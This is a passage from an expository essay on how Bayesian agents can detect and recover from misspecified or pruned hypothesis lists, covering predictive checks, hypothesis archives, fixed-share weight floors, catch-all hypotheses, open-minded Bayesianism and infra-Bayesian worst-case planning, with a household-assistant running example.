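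A check can also expose the problem with the snack orders, which tempering couldn't fix. After 100 orders, the assistant is almost certain of Treats, which predicts 90 orders of sweets with a standard deviation of 3. The user has ordered sweets 60 times, ten standard deviations below that. Health predicts only 10, so it fits even worse. The designer learns that both hypotheses are wrong as they stand, but not that the error is in the model of how people choose. *Bayes*-style repairs need more information than this. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) points out that a failed check may give little guidance on how to build a better model.

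The result also depends on the summary in step 3. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives the example of a coin that alternates between heads and tails. The fair-coin hypothesis passes any test that only counts heads. But 10,000 flips contain 9,999 switches between heads and tails, while a fair coin would produce about 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. According to *Bayesian Workflow* (2020), there is no general way to choose which checks to run, but a few direct checks protect well against gross errors, especially checks on subgroups that the model ignores. The assistant could run separate checks for cups, snacks and old objects.

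### The case for checking

Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, argue that such checks are a central part of Bayesian statistics. In theory, a Bayesian agent is certain that one of its hypotheses is exactly true, while the statistician who wrote them usually believes they are all false. Gelman and Shalizi compare this to the principal-agent problem in economics, the difficulty of getting someone to act in your interests when you can't fully monitor them, and checking lets the statistician monitor the agent.

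Their main example comes from Gelman's research on how income affects voting in the United States. The first model assumed that income had the same effect in every state. Graphs of the survey data showed that the model didn't fit, so the researchers let the effect vary by state. They found that the gap between rich and poor voters was much larger in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that either model was true. After the 2008 election, the improved model also failed when they tried to describe ethnic groups separately.

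Gelman and Shalizi defend testing a hypothesis without a rival, though many Bayesians object that such a test has no place in their framework. The two reply that physicists knew Newtonian physics had serious problems at the start of the twentieth century, before they had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it. This reply is especially convincing for an agent that prunes, because the agent may have deleted the better rival.

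Passing a check is weak evidence for a hypothesis unless the check would probably have failed if the hypothesis were wrong. A month in which the assistant finds nothing old to throw out is no evidence against Keepsakes. With enough data, though, nearly every hypothesis fails. If a coin lands heads 50.1% of the time, the hypothesis that it is fair is off by 20 standard deviations after 100 million flips. The hypothesis of 0.6 was off by as many after 10,000 flips of a fair coin. The agent therefore also has to consider the size of the error, which is 0.1 percentage points for the fair-coin hypothesis and was 10 for the hypothesis of 0.6.

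### A robot that doubts its list

Bobu and colleagues built a test of fit into the robot. It keeps a joint belief about the person's goal and β, the person's reliability in the noisily rational model, rather than assuming a value for β. A high β fits when the goal is on the robot's list, because the person's behaviour looks efficient under that goal. If the goal is missing, the behaviour looks almost random under every hypothesis, and low values of β fit best. The robot can raise an alarm when the most likely β is below a threshold for every goal.

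They tested this with 12 people who guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot considered 19 ways of weighting three features: how efficient the path was, how close the cup stayed to the table, and how far it stayed from a laptop.

| What the people tried to do | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | The right goal, with high confidence, from 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
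| Keep the cup away from their bodies, which was not on the list | Low confidence in every goal, and lower still from all 12 demonstrations together |
| The same, from a starting position where some paths also avoided the laptop | From those paths, high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop |
| Keep the cup close to the table, which was hard to demonstrate well | Often unclear from one demonstration, but right from all 12 together |

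When people correct a robot by pushing it, the robot has to estimate β quickly. Bobu and colleagues use the formula

estimated β = k ÷ (2λ × (strength of the push² − strength of the most efficient push²))

where k and λ are constants, and the most efficient push is the weakest one that would have changed the known features by the same amount. Suppose someone pushes the arm sideways with a strength of 10, and the arm drops as far as a downward push of 2 would have moved it. The difference is 100 − 4 = 96. For a push of 2.5 aimed almost straight down, the difference is 2.25, so the estimate is about 43 times higher. This is how the robot in the earlier experiment recognized pushes it should learn less from.

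After an alarm, the robot could stop and ask, or it could dismiss the correction. Dismissing it prevents the robot from learning the wrong lesson, but a robot that dismissed every correction it couldn't explain would keep discarding evidence that the true hypothesis is missing. Asking is safer. An agent that deletes hypotheses should also stop deleting them while its confidence is low.

The method doesn't distinguish between a list that lacks the right goal and a wrong model of human choice. It can also miss the problem. Suppose the assistant estimates β from the snack orders. It can explain them perfectly by assuming that the user values sweets but picks them only 60% of the time, which takes a β of about 0.4. Whether the method flags this value depends on the threshold.

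### Survivors that pass every test

A false hypothesis passes every check if it predicts the same data as the truth. For example, no test on the snack orders can distinguish the user who gives in to temptation from the one who holds back to please a partner. The guardrail that used entries in a complaints log as its measure of harm would also pass every check until the log first failed.

Gelman and Shalizi accept that even a model that passes every possible check is open to criticism. Longer lists of hypotheses make this problem worse because they are more likely to include a false one that happens to fit. Such a fit can be harmless if the agent only needs to predict, but an assistant that acts on the user's values can predict every order correctly and still put the wrong food in the basket.

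### Keeping an archive

An agent can prepare for failed checks by archiving pruned hypotheses and storing its observations. If a check fails, it computes how likely the stored data are under each archived hypothesis. Because Bayes' rule gives the same result whether observations are processed one at a time or all together, each hypothesis gets exactly the weight it would have had if the agent had never pruned it.

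With the travel agency's 531,441 hypotheses and 10,000 observations, rescoring the whole list takes about 5.3 billion likelihood calculations. Setting the hypotheses aside would have taken just as many, spread over time, so an archive saves computation only if alarms are rare. It can also save memory. If the order of the observations doesn't matter, the assistant can store totals, such as 40 objects rescued and 10 left in the bin.

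The main drawback is the delay. Until a check fails, the assistant acts as if Keepsakes were false and may throw out the grandfather's watch. If the surviving hypotheses pass every check, Keepsakes stays in the archive.

Stored data also let the designer correct a misreading of earlier observations. *Learning Agents with Evolving Hypothesis Classes* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2013) points out that scientists have sometimes revived a rejected theory because they suspected such a misreading. The assistant's designer might decide that people who value health can still order sweets 60% of the time, and correct Health accordingly. On the 100 stored orders, the corrected version is about 33 trillion times as likely as Treats. An agent that had kept only a running weight for Health couldn't make this correction, because that weight already includes the wrong likelihoods.

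### A minimum weight

An agent can also stop any weight from getting too close to zero. Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, studied how to combine the predictions of several experts when the best expert changes from time to time. In their fixed-share method, every expert gives up a small part of its weight after each update, and the others share it. *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)* (2012) gives a convenient form of the rule:

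new weight = (1 − α) × weight after the update + α ÷ N

Here N is the number of hypotheses. No weight can fall below α ÷ N, and with α = 0 the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

With four hypotheses and an α of 0.000004, each hypothesis's probability has a floor of one in a million. As shown earlier, ten rescues that each favor Keepsakes four to one raise it from that floor to about even odds.

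A floor is most useful when the source of the data changes. In the earlier example of a coin whose runs of heads and tails keep doubling in length, an agent that kept both hypotheses took about a third of each run to switch to the better one. With a floor of one in a million, it needs about 20 flips, even if the run lasts for thousands. In the snack example, if the user starts ordering fruit 60% of the time after 100 orders, a floor lets Health recover to even odds after about 31 more orders instead of 100. But if the user's habits don't change, Treats keeps predicting the orders better and Health stays close to the floor.

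Fixed share is equivalent to applying Bayes' rule to sequences of hypotheses. The agent assumes that before each observation, with probability α, a randomly drawn hypothesis becomes the true one. *Adapting to Non-stationarity with Growing Expert Ensembles* (2011) proves a version of this equivalence for lists of hypotheses that grow over time. A designer who adds a floor is therefore assuming that the user's values might change, and the floor is a useful precaution even if that assumption is false.

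*Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) compares fixed share with an ideal method that considers every sequence with at most k changes. Over T observations, the ideal method's extra loss is at most about

(k + 1) × ln N + k × ln(T ÷ k)

and well-tuned fixed share comes close to this. For one change among four hypotheses in 10,000 observations, the formula gives about 12, or 17 bits. At 2 bits per rescue, an assistant that has deleted Keepsakes loses more than that after nine rescues.

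The floor saves no computation, however, because the agent still has to score every hypothesis after every observation. It also takes weight away from hypotheses that the evidence supports. With 531,441 hypotheses and a floor of one in a million, more than half of the total weight is fixed regardless of the evidence. *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (2019) describes a variant that imposes the minimum directly by moving to the closest set of weights in which none is below it. The minimums still add up, so this doesn't help with a long list. A cautious agent also needs a working set that excludes hypotheses at the floor, or the hypothesis about milk cartons will block it forever.

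### Room for something else

Neither an archive nor a floor can supply a hypothesis that the agent never had. The philosopher Abner Shimony suggested adding a catch-all hypothesis, which covers everything that nobody has seriously proposed yet. But a catch-all doesn't specify how often a user rescues a postcard.

A designer could have the catch-all assign a probability of 0.5 to every yes-or-no observation. Suppose the catch-all starts at a weight of 0.01 in an assistant that has discarded the Keepsakes hypothesis. If the user rescues eight of ten old objects, the catch-all's odds rise from 1:99 to about 6:1. The catch-all doesn't imply any particular action, but its higher odds give the assistant a reason to ask the user.

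This alarm can fail if the other hypotheses predict a more common event well. Suppose they correctly give a 90% probability to the user closing the bedroom door each night. On average, the catch-all then loses about 0.37 in log odds every night and gains only 0.64 for each old object, if the user rescues 80% of them. With one old object every 20 nights, the catch-all soon has almost no weight. A separate predictive check on old objects would still detect the problem. Gelman and Shalizi add that even if statisticians could calculate the likelihood of a catch-all, including it would generally change the posterior substantially.

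### Adding hypotheses along the way

Wenmackers and Romeijn developed Shimony's idea into open-minded Bayesianism. In one version, the agent reserves some prior weight for the catch-all but otherwise ignores it while learning. When someone proposes a new hypothesis, the agent gives it part of the reserve as its prior weight, then calculates its posterior weight from all the past data.

*On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) proves that this agent's predictions can fail to converge on the truth, even after the truth is on its list. Suppose the coin is fair, the agent already considers that hypothesis, and the reserve is 0.01. After 20 flips, someone proposes a hypothesis that assigns probability 1 to the exact sequence so far and 0.9 to heads on the next flip. The agent gives it half the reserve. It fits the past flips 2²⁰ times better than the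 fair coin, so the agent now favors it over the fair coin by more than 5,000 to one.

Later flips count against the newcomer, but by then someone may have proposed another hypothesis that fits every flip so far. If each newcomer gets half as much prior weight as the one before, the reserve of prior weight never runs out. In the simplest version of the example, lengthening the wait between newcomers by one flip each time is then enough to keep the agent's prediction for the next flip from ever settling at 0.5.

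The guarantee still holds if only finitely many hypotheses are added. Without such a limit, an agent that also prunes could delete the true hypothesis after a new one is added. Ville's inequality doesn't rule this out, because it applies to bets placed before the coin flips, and a hypothesis written afterward can be fitted to the results.

Sterkenburg and de Heide repair the scheme by treating each new hypothesis as if it had predicted the past as well as the agent did. Its posterior weight then equals the prior weight assigned to it from the reserve, 0.005 in the example. They prove that once the true hypothesis is on the list, the agent's predictions for the next observation converge to the right probabilities, however many false hypotheses are added later. They conjecture that its predictions about the more distant future converge too.

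The drawback is that old evidence no longer counts for a new hypothesis. If the designer thinks of Keepsakes only after ten rescues, it starts at 0.005 and needs four more rescues to reach even odds. The corrected version of Health also has to start again, because the designer chose the figure of 60% after seeing the orders. Instead of leading Treats by 33 trillion to one, it starts behind and needs about 17 more orders on average to catch up. The stored data can fairly count for an archived hypothesis if someone wrote that hypothesis before the data arrived, so it is worth keeping an archive even when new hypotheses are easy to generate.

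Sterkenburg and de Heide leave open when an agent should add hypotheses, but they suggest that it could do so when its current ones fit the data poorly. Sunehag and Hutter propose drawing new hypotheses at random, favouring those that are simple and likely given the evidence, so a missing hypothesis becomes more likely to be added as evidence for it accumulates. In their framework, hypotheses are made up of laws that make definite predictions, and each contradicted prediction eliminates at least one law. Once the true laws are on the list, the number of laws limits the number of errors. Hypotheses about people rarely make predictions definite enough to be eliminated this way.

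### Hypotheses that leave probabilities open

In infra-Bayesianism, which grew out of Kosoy's research programme, each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. A hypothesis is true if the real distribution is anywhere in its set, so it doesn't have to get every probability right. One hypothesis might be that the user rescues between 40% and 90% of old objects, with no assumption about what determines the rate. The agent gives the distributions in a set no relative weights, a situation economists call Knightian uncertainty. It chooses the plan whose lowest expected value over the set is highest.

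*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* illustrates the idea with a bet. There are two questions, each equally likely to have the answer yes or no, and a predictor called Omega chooses which one to ask. A correct answer wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob, a Bayesian who assumes that Omega's choice has nothing to do with whether he is right, expects to gain 5 cents and accepts. But Omega can predict Bob's answers and asks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob is right about both questions only a quarter of the time, so he loses 47.5 cents per round on average. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, considers every way in which Omega might choose. She refuses because every bet has a negative worst case.

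After an observation, an infra-Bayesian agent still counts the outcomes that were ruled out, by adding their expected value to a fixed term in its calculations. Suppose a distribution gave the observed outcome a probability of 0.6, and the alternative would have been worth 0.5. The agent multiplies future value under that distribution by 0.6 and adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. This keeps its later choices consistent with the plan it made at the start. If every set contains just one distribution, the method reduces to Bayes' rule.

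Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working agent of this kind. In one test, the agent chose between two slot-machine arms whose chances of paying out could change at every step. The first arm's chance was always between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second's between 0.4 and 0.8. The agent always chose the second arm because it guaranteed an average of at least 0.4. It would have done so even if the first arm had paid more for many steps, since past payouts reveal nothing about the next step. A Bayesian agent's choice depends on its prior, though a uniform prior would also favor the second arm.

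Another test resembles the problem of pruning an unlikely hypothesis that predicts a disaster. One arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent had to learn which was which. In risky worlds, the better arm also had a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned ordinary probabilities to which arm was better, but had Knightian uncertainty about whether the world was risky. The Bayesian agents in the table always chose the arm with the higher expected reward.

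| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Agent's prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In the risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In the mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about a hundred times higher than the Bayesian's, because it kept avoiding an arm that was nearly always harmless.

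The large advantage depends on how wrong the Bayesian's prior was. The regret figures imply that using the better arm gained 0.4 per step in a safe world and lost 9.6 in a risky one. A Bayesian that knew which arm was better would therefore avoid that arm if it gave the risky worlds a probability above 4%. But an agent that had pruned the risky worlds as too unlikely would have no reason to avoid the arm.

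Aryal and colleagues also report that their agent chose well in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which the payoff depends on someone's prediction of the agent's choice. They gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. Their implementation handles only small sets of hypotheses and decisions that don't change the agent's future situation. Its guarantees allow regret to grow in proportion to time.

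A commenter on *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* questioned whether agents need the theory, since a learner can sometimes identify a process that it can't simulate. For example, a hidden function might take a network of points and return the size of either the largest group in which all points are connected or the largest group in which none are. Both are hard to compute in general, but the learner can tell them apart by asking about a fully connected network, where the first equals the number of points and the second equals 1. Someone replied that such cases are contrived, and that no list we could write down and learn from is likely to include an exact description of the real universe.

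That reply is plausible, but the set must still include the truth. If a designer assumes that users rescue between 10% and 30% of old objects, the set excludes a user who rescues 80%. If the set is very wide, planning for the worst case can prevent the agent from doing anything useful. For example, an assistant with Knightian uncertainty about whether the user collects milk cartons may never throw one out.
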